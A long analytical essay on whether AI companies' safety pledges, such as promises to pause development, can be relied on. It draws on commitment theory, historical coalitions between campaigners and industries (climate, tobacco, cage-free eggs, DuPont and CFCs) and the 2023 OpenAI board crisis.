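A pause in AI development can be divided into short periods. Two rivals could agree to stop for a week, check on each other, and then stop for another week, so a company whose rival cheated would lose about a week of its lead. This requires a way to detect cheating within the week. A vote on a law can't be divided, nor can a decision to publish a model's weights, since nobody can take them back. In those cases, the parties can only test each other on smaller matters, which proves little about what they will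 do when the stakes are much higher.

### Reputation and staff

A public pledge binds a company if breaking it would damage the company's reputation. For that to happen, Schelling notes, the public has to know both what the company promised and what it did. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it hadn't set the basic amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A company that promises to delay a model has the same problem unless it has already published its schedule.

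Fifteen AI companies made safety pledges to the White House in 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that they had kept their pledges. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For the pledge to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and some companies may have kept their security measures secret for good reasons. But without such evidence, the public can't tell whether a company has broken its promise, and so can't punish it for doing so.

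Even if everyone would notice a broken promise, the penalty may be too small to prevent it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Customers might likewise forgive a company that broke a pledge to a safety group and released a much better product.

The company's own staff may be harder to ignore. Schelling describes union leaders who rouse their members before wage talks, so that managers can see the leaders couldn't accept a low offer even if they wanted to. The head of an AI company could do something similar by telling every recruit in writing what the company will do at the critical moment. If the company then did something else, some of them would leave or talk to the press.

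Employees can help enforce a promise by threatening to quit, but only if they know what the company is doing and can afford to leave. A company can restrict knowledge of a secret training run to a few loyal people, and employees may hesitate to damage a company whose shares they hold. The threat also weakens as AI systems take over more of the employees' research. It is still one of the few remedies that can work within days, without waiting for a court or an election.

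### Escape clauses

A company can also fail to help without breaking its promise, if the promise contains an exception that covers the crisis. Military allies can do the same. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language, as the American treaty with Taiwan does. Allowing for that language, Reiter finds no clear violations, even though by the strict count in Storm's review, defence pacts were honoured only about 14% of the time.

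An AI company that promises to pause when its models become dangerous has good reason to want an exception for when its competitors don't pause too. An ally who shares Scott Alexander's fear of a careless rival taking the lead might even ask the company to continue rather than pause alone.

Suppose there are ten possible crises. In two, an accident frightens every company into stopping. In the other eight, at least one competitor carries on. The company keeps its promise in all ten by pausing in the first two and carrying on in the rest. But it would probably have paused in those two without any promise. The ally needed the promise for the other eight, when pausing would have hurt the company, and the exception covers all of them.

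The exception can even prevent a pause that every company wants. If companies A and B each promise to pause only if the other does, they can both pause or both carry on without breaking a promise. They will both carry on if each waits for the other to pause first.

How reasonable the exception is depends on the help promised. It makes the most sense for a long pause. It makes less sense for letting in outside evaluators, which reduces the company's lead only a little, and hardly any sense for supporting a law that would bind all its competitors, because the purpose of such a law is to make them follow.

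If a company promises to pause when it judges the danger great enough, outsiders cannot check whether it has kept the promise. An exception for competitors is easier to check because it depends on facts such as whether a rival has released a model. Schelling advises anyone making a threat to leave as little room for judgement as possible and to tie the threat to visible acts, such as carrying a weapon rather than using one. An AI company could similarly name a test score or an amount of computing power that would trigger a pause. Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the company may find ways to stay just below it, but outsiders can see whether the company has crossed it.

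Some promises depend on both an outside event and the company's own judgment. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. A rival's progress triggers the promise, but OpenAI judges whether the rival qualifies. A promise to pause "unless we judge that others are not following" is weaker still, because a company that wants to continue can usually find someone who hasn't stopped.

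Even the scope of a pledge can depend on rivals' models. The White House pledges of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore release a new model that the pledges didn't cover. Wang and colleagues report that the version announced in September covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### What would make competitors follow

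An exception for competitors does little damage if the competitors are likely to follow. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make an AI company more willing to develop its systems responsibly when it depends on others to do the same:

1. High trust: it is more confident that the others will cooperate.
2. Shared upside: it expects to gain more if everyone cooperates.
3. Low exposure: it expects to lose less if it cooperates and the others don't.
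4. Low advantage: it expects to gain less by defecting while the others cooperate.
5. Shared downside: it expects a worse result if everyone defects.

With two companies, let p be the chance that the other cooperates. A company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. It does better by cooperating if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Take a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. The left side is 3p and the right side is 4p + 1, so the company defects however much it trusts its rival. Now suppose that customers would leave a careless company for a careful one, which lowers c to 2. The company then cooperates if p is above one half. If it also comes to believe that carelessness by both companies would be disastrous for itself, so that d falls to −1, it cooperates whatever it expects its rival to do and wouldn't need an exception for competitors.

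A crisis could change these factors in ways that make the promise less credible. When two leaders are nearly tied, even a little carelessness may decide which wins, so c rises. Very fast progress would also make repeated dealings a weaker reason to keep the promise.

Companies could agree in advance to pause together, but they may worry about breaking competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers whether authorities might treat safety agreements between AI companies as unlawful restrictions on output. Felstead says that even an unfounded fear of this could discourage such agreements, and that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what was allowed. Without some legal protection, competition law could keep a company from arranging a joint pause, and the company could later refuse to pause because no competitor has agreed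 to join.

A technical remedy might be possible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices for AI chips that would let their owner accept a set of rules for a fixed time. Even the owner couldn't cancel the rules, and rivals could verify that they were in force. Two companies could each commit on condition that the other did, so A and B would no longer be waiting for each other. If they renewed the commitment well before it ran out, a refusal to renew would give some warning. This would work only if the devices were hard to tamper with and neither company had enough other chips to carry on without them.

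### Five questions to ask about a pledge

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a company's promise can ask:

- Who decides that the moment has come?
- Who can verify what the company does then?
- Who can enforce the promise?
- What would breaking it cost the company, compared with what it would gain?
- Can the safety side still withhold something the company wants?

Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes this pledge: "If we conclude that one of our models could cause a catastrophe, we will pause the training of more capable models for three months, unless other leading developers carry on." In return, a safety group has publicly endorsed Larkfield and helped it recruit forty researchers.

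Larkfield decides both whether the model is dangerous and which developers count as leading. If it names five, and each has an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is about one in three. So even if most companies are willing to pause, at least one of the five will probably continue, which releases Larkfield from its promise.

Only Larkfield's staff can see whether training has stopped, and nobody can enforce the pledge because the group has no contract. Suppose each week of Larkfield's lead is worth $500 million, so a thirteen-week pause would cost it $6.5 billion. Breaking the pledge would save that money, but some researchers would leave and newspapers would criticise the company, which might cost it $500 million, a thirteenth of what it saved.

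The group can't take back its help with recruiting, but it can withdraw its endorsement and encourage the researchers to leave. That has some value, though Larkfield has already included it in the $500 million.

The group could ask for a better pledge before giving its support. An outside evaluator could use a published test to decide when the pause begins, and inspect Larkfield's computers every week. The pause would begin regardless of what competitors did, and end early only if the evaluator found that one of them was still training a more capable model. Larkfield could also place $2 billion with an independent holder, which it would lose if it broke the pledge. Together with the $500 million in other losses, this could enforce a pause of up to five weeks. But if the crisis raised the value of each week to $5 billion, the same penalties would enforce a pause of only half a week.

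## How earlier coalitions between campaigners and industries ended

Campaigners made deals with industries long before anyone asked an AI company to pause, and several of those deals have since ended. None had a commitment device as strong as Larkfield's $2 billion deposit, so when the companies were supposed to provide the help they had promised, they were mostly free to do what suited them.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

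A campaigner and a business can back the same rule without sharing a goal. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, uses the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors one day a week.

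Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government and expected businesses to welcome anyone who tried to get rid of expensive rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. A well-designed rule can protect a company from competitors or new technology while the public believes it serves only the public interest.

The Baptists and the bootleggers don't have to promise each other anything, because each group has its own reasons to want the ban on Sunday liquor sales. The commitment problem arises only when the Baptists want something more. If they ask the police to raid illegal sellers, the bootleggers will oppose them, and the Baptists could not have predicted this from twenty years of reliable support for Sunday closing.

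A business can also lose interest in a rule it used to defend. Yandle's example is the telephone company AT&T, which regulation had long protected as a monopoly. Microwave links, computers and satellites later opened up more profitable fields, but the same regulation kept AT&T out of them, so its monopoly seemed less worth defending.

### The climate partnership

In January 2007 ten large companies and four environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). NRDC's *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007) lists BP America, General Electric, the electricity company Duke Energy and the heavy machinery maker Caterpillar among the founders. The partnership asked Congress for a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. According to Environmental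 Protection's *Businesses, Environmental Groups Offer U.S. Climate Change Policy Recommendations* (2007), it wanted to cut emissions by 10% to 30% within 15 years and by 60% to 80% by 2050.

The companies gained a part in writing the law and a reputation for responsibility, while the environmental groups gained business support that they hoped would win over Republicans. The oil company ConocoPhillips also benefited more immediately. On the day it joined the US Climate Action Partnership, in April 2007, the investment firm Trillium withdrew a shareholder resolution pressing the company to invest more in low-carbon technology. Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010) says Trillium was encouraged by the company's announcement and by a pledge from its chief executive, Jim Mulva, that more efforts were under way.

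The promised help was needed in 2009, when Barack Obama had just become president and his party controlled both houses of Congress. USCAP published a detailed blueprint in January, and Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey based their bill on it. In May, five environmental groups and 23 companies, including BP, Caterpillar and ConocoPhillips, signed a letter urging a House committee to approve the bill (USCAP, 2009). The letter also said that the bill did not follow every recommendation, and that individual members would keep working with Congress on the rest.

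The House passed the bill on 26 June by 219 votes to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. If those eight Republicans had voted against it, the bill would have failed by nine votes.

By August ConocoPhillips was urging people to tell their senators they opposed the bill. Grist (2009), an environmental magazine, noted that the company was still a member of USCAP. ConocoPhillips, BP and Shell also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that was organising rallies against the bill. In November oil companies circulated a plan inside USCAP to shift more of the cost of transport emissions from refiners to consumers, but the partnership apparently did not accept it.

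On 16 February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar announced that they would not renew their memberships. ConocoPhillips was a large refiner and one of the country's largest gas producers. It said that the House bill and the Senate's proposals treated transport fuels unfairly and ignored what natural gas could do (ConocoPhillips, 2010). The company said it still wanted a federal law with mandatory cuts. When a reporter asked whether ConocoPhillips had lived up to Trillium's expectations, a Trillium vice president answered, "No, quite the opposite."

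No company had clearly broken its promise. The partnership had endorsed a general type of climate law, and its May letter left each member free to seek changes. ConocoPhillips could therefore support a climate bill in principle while campaigning against the only one that had passed either house of Congress.

In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Skocpol (2013) compared the climate campaign with the campaign for health insurance reform, which succeeded in the same Congress. She argued that USCAP bound environmental groups more tightly than companies. Companies could "double their bottom-line bets" by bargaining for good terms inside USCAP while their trade associations lobbied against the result. Environmental groups had to stand by whatever they had agreed to, or the partnership would fall apart, so they kept giving ground, for example on free permits for polluters.

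A hypothetical example shows why a company can gain from both joining a climate partnership and letting its trade association fight the resulting law. The law has a 50% chance of passing and would cost an oil company $1 billion, so its expected cost is $500 million. If the company joins the partnership and gets the terms softened so that the law would cost it only $400 million, the expected cost falls to $200 million. If its trade association then cuts the chance of passage to 40%, the expected cost falls to $160 million. The softer terms weaken the company's reason to fight, since cutting the chance of passage by 10 points now saves it $40 million instead of $100 million, but it still has a reason to fight unless the law would cost it nothing.

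The health campaign had an ally in Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that spent $47 million over two years organising in the states. The coalition demanded a government-run insurance plan, but dropped that demand near the end and kept supporting the bill. The climate campaign spent more, but mostly on negotiation in Washington and vague advertising, and it had no ally of comparable strength demanding a tougher law.

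Eric Pooley had covered the climate bill as a journalist before joining the Environmental Defense Fund, a founding member of USCAP. He replied in Grist that she had blamed the most effective part of the campaign. He credited USCAP with ending corporate America's effective veto over climate laws and called it the biggest reason the bill passed the House. He said nobody had expected USCAP to win the Senate alone, and the other alliances it needed, with unions, veterans and faith groups, never became strong enough. David Roberts, also in Grist, thought everyone would be praising the strategy if not for the recession or the Senate's filibuster, which lets 41 of 100 senators block a bill.

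Skocpol doubted that the bill had come so close. In her reply, also in Grist, she noted that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out a procedure that would have let a climate bill pass with 51 votes. She thought the main obstacle was that the Republican party had moved sharply to the right, and that business support could not overcome this. The Senate's Democratic leader gave up on passing the bill in July 2010.

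The three departures probably had little effect on the outcome, because the bill was already stuck. Twenty of the 23 companies that had signed the May letter did not leave in February, and Shell stayed even though it was also an oil company. But the companies that stayed may have had less influence than the bill's opponents. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how the bill would have changed the value of each listed company, and concluded that lobbying by companies expected to lose value was more effective than lobbying by those expected to gain. According to UC Santa Barbara, they also estimated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%. Such estimates depend heavily on how well share prices reflect investors' expectations, but they suggest that campaigners who count the companies on their side should also ask how much the others stand to lose.

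### Two bargains over tobacco

The attorneys general of many American states had sued the cigarette companies over the cost of treating smokers, and on 20 June 1997 they announced a settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years. They would also accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration and limits on advertising. In return, the settlement would protect them from class actions, in which many smokers sue together, and limit their other legal liability.

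The attorneys general had no power to grant this protection, so the agreement, which National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997) reproduces, was a proposal for legislation. Congress had taken no part in the deal, though the White House knew more about it. *Announced to Trounced*, a law journal's history of the talks, describes a lawyer on the anti-tobacco side, who was also President Clinton's brother-in-law, telephoning a presidential aide to check the sum.

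Health campaigners were divided over the proposed tobacco settlement. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids had joined the negotiations, while others, including the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop, objected to protecting the companies from lawsuits. By January 1998 Congress had moved away from many of the deal's terms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Tobacco Settlement Isn't Setting Congress on Fire* (1998).

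On 1 April a Senate committee approved a tougher bill from John McCain by 19 votes to 1. CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement* says the bill would have cost the companies at least another $150 billion and left out the limits on liability they had sought. A week later Steven Goldstone, the head of RJR Nabisco, declared the settlement dead and blamed Congress, Clinton and health activists for abandoning it. California Healthline's *Settlement* reports that the other four major companies quickly agreed.

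Some people in Congress and the White House wrongly thought the companies were bluffing. The industry fought the bill with an advertising campaign that Democracy Now!'s *Tobacco Industry Continues to Thrive* puts at $40 million. On 17 June, Senate Republican leaders sent the bill back to committee, where it died.

The companies had offered money and restraint in exchange for legal protection, and the Senate committee demanded more while removing most of that protection, so it would be unfair to say the companies broke a promise. They had offered to accept regulation as part of the exchange, and they treated a bill without the protection as an attack. Campaigners who thought the companies had already conceded regulation, and that Congress could simply ask for more, had misread the offer. *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), by the veteran tobacco-control campaigner Michael Pertschuk, describes the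 movement's failure to agree on what it would accept. Koop's side could answer that a law protecting the companies from lawsuits would have taken away one of the public's few weapons against them.

That November the states and the companies tried again, without Congress. *Attorneys General Announce Tobacco Settlement Proposal* (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 1998) lists curbs on marketing, the release of secret industry documents, and $1.5 billion for an anti-smoking campaign. The companies would pay the states roughly $200 billion but would not come under the FDA. This smaller bargain took effect because the states could drop their own lawsuits without anyone's permission.

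Philip Morris, the largest of the companies, next came to support a law that would let the FDA regulate cigarettes. McDaniel and Malone studied its released internal documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005) and concluded that the company hoped regulation would repair its public image, make it look like a legitimate business again and improve its position in court.

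Philip Morris kept up this support for years, as it had said it would. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), similar bills passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, but neither became law. Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009.

Rivals that opposed the law thought Philip Morris backed it to protect its lead. The company sold 50.4% of American cigarettes in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Limits on advertising do little harm to a brand as famous as Marlboro, but make it harder for a smaller brand to become known. The law also made it harder to bring new tobacco products to market. Several public health professionals opposed the law too, and told Democracy Now! that Philip Morris had largely shaped it. The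 law barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright, and its ban on flavoured cigarettes left out menthol.

In August 2009 R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and other companies, but not Philip Morris, sued to block parts of the law. Eleven health and consumer groups supported the law in court, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Eleven Health & Consumer Groups Urge Federal Court* (2009) describes, so campaigners and the largest cigarette company were now supporting the same law against the rest of the industry.

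Philip Morris still had roughly half the market for most of the next decade. That fits the claim that the law protected it, but it might have kept its lead anyway. The two sides of the dispute also disagree less than they seem to, because a law can protect the largest company's share while shrinking the whole market, and health campaigners should care much more about how many people smoke than about whose cigarettes they buy. The most important objection is that a tougher law might have been possible without Philip Morris. This seems doubtful, since Congress had passed no such law in the decade after the McCain bill failed, but it can't be ruled out.

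### The egg agreement and the pledges that followed

Most American egg producers kept hens in bare wire cages that gave each bird 67 square inches, less than a sheet of letter paper. Californians voted in 2008 to ban such cages from 2015, and the Humane Society of the United States, which had led that campaign, was preparing ballot measures in Washington and Oregon. Producers faced the prospect of a different rule in every state.

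On 7 July 2011 the Humane Society and United Egg Producers, the industry's main association, agreed to lobby together for a federal law. The law would require producers to replace bare cages over 15 to 18 years with larger ones that had perches, nesting areas and 124 to 144 square inches of space per hen. Egg cartons would have to state how the hens had lived. The law would also override state rules on hens' housing, the provision producers wanted most.

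The Humane Society suspended its ballot measures in both states, though it had argued for years that hens should not live in cages at all. Some smaller groups thought the Humane Society had conceded too much. The Humane Farming Association called the proposal the "Rotten Egg Bill" and campaigned against it because it would have written cages into federal law and stopped voters in any state from banning them.

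The egg producers kept their promise to lobby for the bill when it reached Congress in January 2012, and again when its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2013. They worked alongside their recent opponents. But associations of beef and pork producers, and the American Farm Bureau Federation, lobbied against it. These groups owned no laying hens, but feared that a federal rule on cages for hens would lead to rules for pigs and cattle. The bill never came to a vote in either chamber. In February 2014 Congress passed a large farm law without it, and the Humane Society and the egg producers let their agreement lapse.

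A coalition can fail even if everyone in it is honest. The campaigners and the egg producers both wanted the law but could not get it passed. An ally that had checked only whether the egg producers would keep their word would have been right to trust them, but would have missed the risk that the law would fail anyway.

The Humane Society had lost about two and a half years, but it could withdraw its support. It returned to state campaigns, and voters in Massachusetts in 2016 and California in 2018 approved laws that went further than the federal bill. Washington and Oregon passed cage-free laws in 2019, eight years after the group had suspended its ballot measures there. It is hard to say whether hens would have been better off under the federal bill. The bill would have set enforceable standards in every state, but it would have left most hens in cages and might have made the later state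 laws impossible.

Animal groups also campaigned to change what egg buyers purchased. In response, McDonald's in 2015 and Walmart in 2016 promised to move to cage-free eggs by 2025, and hundreds of other companies made similar promises. These pledges are unusually good evidence about promises of later action because they have a deadline and a checkable outcome.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups that tracks cage-free pledges around the world, reported in both 2024 and 2025 that companies had fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges already due. McDonald's reached its American target about two years early. Others did much worse. Kroger, a supermarket chain, replaced its 2025 goal with a target of about 70% cage-free eggs by 2030. Walmart's pledge had always depended on supply, affordability and customer demand, so it could miss its deadline without clearly breaking its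 word. In 2024, about 40% of American hens lived outside cages, partly because of state laws.

The nine-in-ten rate is a share of companies, not of eggs. If nine small café chains that each buy a million eggs keep their pledges, and a supermarket that buys a billion doesn't, 90% of the pledges have been kept but they cover less than 1% of the eggs. The campaigners who won the pledges also did the counting, and they left out pledges whose deadlines had not yet arrived. Even so, the rate is far better than chance. Most of the companies had made their pledges under threat rather than out of friendship, and the campaigners who had threatened them were still there to complain when the deadlines came.

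### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer, told Congress that year that it would stop making any CFC that credible evidence showed to threaten health. Its chairman repeated the promise in newspaper advertisements in 1975.

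DuPont made its promise to the public and to Congress, not to a partner as the egg producers did. In return, it wanted regulation to wait while scientists studied the problem. It got part of what it wanted when the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 but left their other uses alone. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, then dropped most of this work around 1980, when new rules looked less likely and customers had no reason to pay more for a safer chemical.

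By the late 1980s, the evidence against CFCs was much stronger. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC use by about the end of the century. Measurements over Antarctica that autumn pointed to chlorine from CFCs as the cause of the ozone loss.

On 22 February 1988 Senators Max Baucus, David Durenberger and Robert Stafford wrote to DuPont, reminding it of its promise and asking it to stop making CFCs. Richard Heckert, by then the chairman, refused on 4 March, arguing that the evidence did not yet show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere, by about 1.7% to 3% between 1969 and 1986 in the latitudes where most Americans and Europeans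 live. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

The new science best explains the timing of DuPont's reversal. The treaty was already six months old when Heckert refused, and DuPont's chemists can't have made much progress on substitutes in the next 20 days. The Senate approved the treaty on 14 March, but everyone had expected that. Between the refusal and the reversal, DuPont learned that the damage had reached populated regions. One of its scientists, Mack McFarland, had taken part in the panel's work, which must have made the findings harder to dismiss.

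DuPont could also afford to act on the science. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the Montreal Protocol was going to take away half of that business anyway. The treaty would also limit foreign rivals, so DuPont's customers could not simply turn to a less scrupulous producer. DuPont had resumed its search for substitutes in 1986 and had the money and the chemists to become a leading seller of them, so it stood to gain from stopping CFC production, which would help create a market for them.

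James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe put most weight on these commercial motives in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), which examines DuPont's strategy on regulation. Their account is persuasive, particularly on why the company had accepted international limits by the time of the treaty, but it explains DuPont's actions in March 1988 less well. If DuPont had already decided to profit from leaving the business, it could have accepted the senators' invitation and taken the credit. Instead it refused in writing and had to reverse itself publicly within three weeks, so it seems more likely that the company changed its mind.

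It is harder to judge how much the promise itself did, because DuPont might have made the same announcement on 24 March without it. Three senators were able to quote the promise, and it committed DuPont to the idea that evidence should decide the matter. But DuPont had kept the right to decide which evidence was credible, and it used that right to keep selling CFCs for almost three years after the discovery over Antarctica. Some of what it sold in those years is still in the atmosphere, where CFCs can stay for many decades.

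Once it began, the phase-out went faster than DuPont had planned or the treaty had originally required. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol to end nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996. DuPont had intended to stop selling CFCs in the United States a year earlier, but the Environmental Protection Agency asked it to continue through 1995 so that people could still get their cars' air conditioners serviced.

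### The cases compared

| Coalition or promise | When the help came due | What the industry did | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate partnership | Climate bill in Congress, 2009–10 | Three companies left, and most others stayed | The bill put heavy costs on transport fuels |
| Tobacco settlement | McCain's bill, 1998 | Withdrew and helped to defeat the bill | The price rose and the legal protection was gone |
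| FDA tobacco law | Passage in 2009 | Philip Morris supported it, and rivals sued | The law suited the market leader |
| Egg agreement | Federal bill, 2012–14 | Egg producers kept supporting the bill | They wanted one national rule, but other farm groups blocked it |
| DuPont's promise | Senators' letter, 1988 | Refused, then agreed within three weeks | New evidence, once a treaty bound rivals and substitutes were in prospect |

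There is little sign in any of these cases that a company acted out of gratitude for earlier support. ConocoPhillips had received more goodwill from environmental groups than DuPont ever did, but still left its coalition. For most of the companies that helped, the rule cost little or would also restrain their rivals. DuPont gave up the most by abandoning an entire product, but that product was a small part of its business. A leading AI company that paused would be holding back the product that nearly all its other plans depended on.

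Campaigners also had trouble with people outside their bargains. The tobacco companies and the attorneys general needed Congress to act, and the egg producers could not control the beef and pork industries. For similar reasons, an AI company could sincerely support a law and still fail to get it passed.

These five cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can show how such coalitions hold or break, but not how often. Historians write about coalitions that ended in a famous treaty or a public quarrel, and seldom about those that quietly kept their promises or dissolved unnoticed. Only the cage-free pledges provide even a rough rate of how often promises were kept, and most companies could keep those pledges by paying a little more for eggs.

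## Board seats, trusts and other control over AI companies

A safety-focused actor with power over a company doesn't have to rely on the company to return favors. A majority of the directors, for example, can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back as chief executive within five days.

### The seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) said it made its $30 million grant because it wanted to be close to a company that was trying to build transformative AI, led the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, and that close involvement with one of them would make safety research look more legitimate, improve the careers of people who wanted to do it, and teach the funder about the field. It also doubted that anyone could plan for events more than ten years away, so it preferred a relationship that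 would help it respond to whatever happened.

Karnofsky planned to use his board seat to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. A director gets these by persuasion, and the published terms gave him no veto.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy's grant can't have meant much to OpenAI financially, so the company must have wanted the validation. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Defenders of the grant agree that OpenAI didn't depend on the money, but they conclude that it did little to speed the company up and that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the leaders' agenda. Both sides could be right about the money, but a company that doesn't need a grant won't give up much control to get it.

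Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that September, but the published terms gave the funder no right to name a successor. Open Philanthropy's formal influence over OpenAI had therefore ended about two years before the crisis.

In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary, which could take investors' money but remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, more than 400 times the size of the grant.

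### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Three directors left during 2023 and the others didn't agree on replacements, so six remained. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI, while Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley were outsiders. Sutskever and the outsiders made a majority.

On Friday 17 November the directors dismissed Altman on a video call and announced, without giving an example, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only just before the public did.

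Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take Altman back, and Murati and other executives wanted him back too. He came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The directors reportedly approached Dario Amodei about leading OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic, but he declined. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. The signers included Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

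Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo, who stayed. Altman gave up his seat and accepted an investigation, but he was a director again by March 2024.

The directors lost to OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, although no court had overruled them and nobody had found a flaw in their legal power. The staff could leave together, and they had a financial reason to want Altman back, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so it could offer the staff a place to continue their work. If the directors had held firm, much of the research might have moved to Microsoft, where they had no say, so they could have destroyed OpenAI without slowing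 AI down much.

### Why the board lost

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that the episode had shown that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments had to regulate AI companies.

Altman's defenders think the board misused its power. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. If that is right, the crisis is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

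But OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Trust and safety are also hard to separate here, because directors can't oversee the safety of what a company builds if they can't believe its chief executive. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that she and other directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

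Others blame poor preparation. The directors had no permanent successor ready, and they asked hundreds of employees to accept the loss of a popular leader without telling them what he had done. They may have kept the plan secret because they feared Altman would rally support against it. That fear doesn't explain why they still gave no details over the following days, when he was rallying support anyway.

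With better preparation, the board might have kept Altman out. A detailed account of his conduct could have persuaded some employees to wait, and a respected successor could have reassured Microsoft. But Microsoft would still have had its licence, and employees would still have had a financial interest in selling their shares. Halting a valuable model would be harder for a board than replacing one executive, because staff and investors would lose money however well the board explained its decision.

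### What the nonprofit and the states can compel

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake.

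According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware added a condition that on questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

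On paper this is a strong control right. Normally, an internal group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee would have to learn of a problem in time and then overrule him. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him some distance from the company. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would be overruling a company they help to run. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth also depends on the value of its stake in the company.

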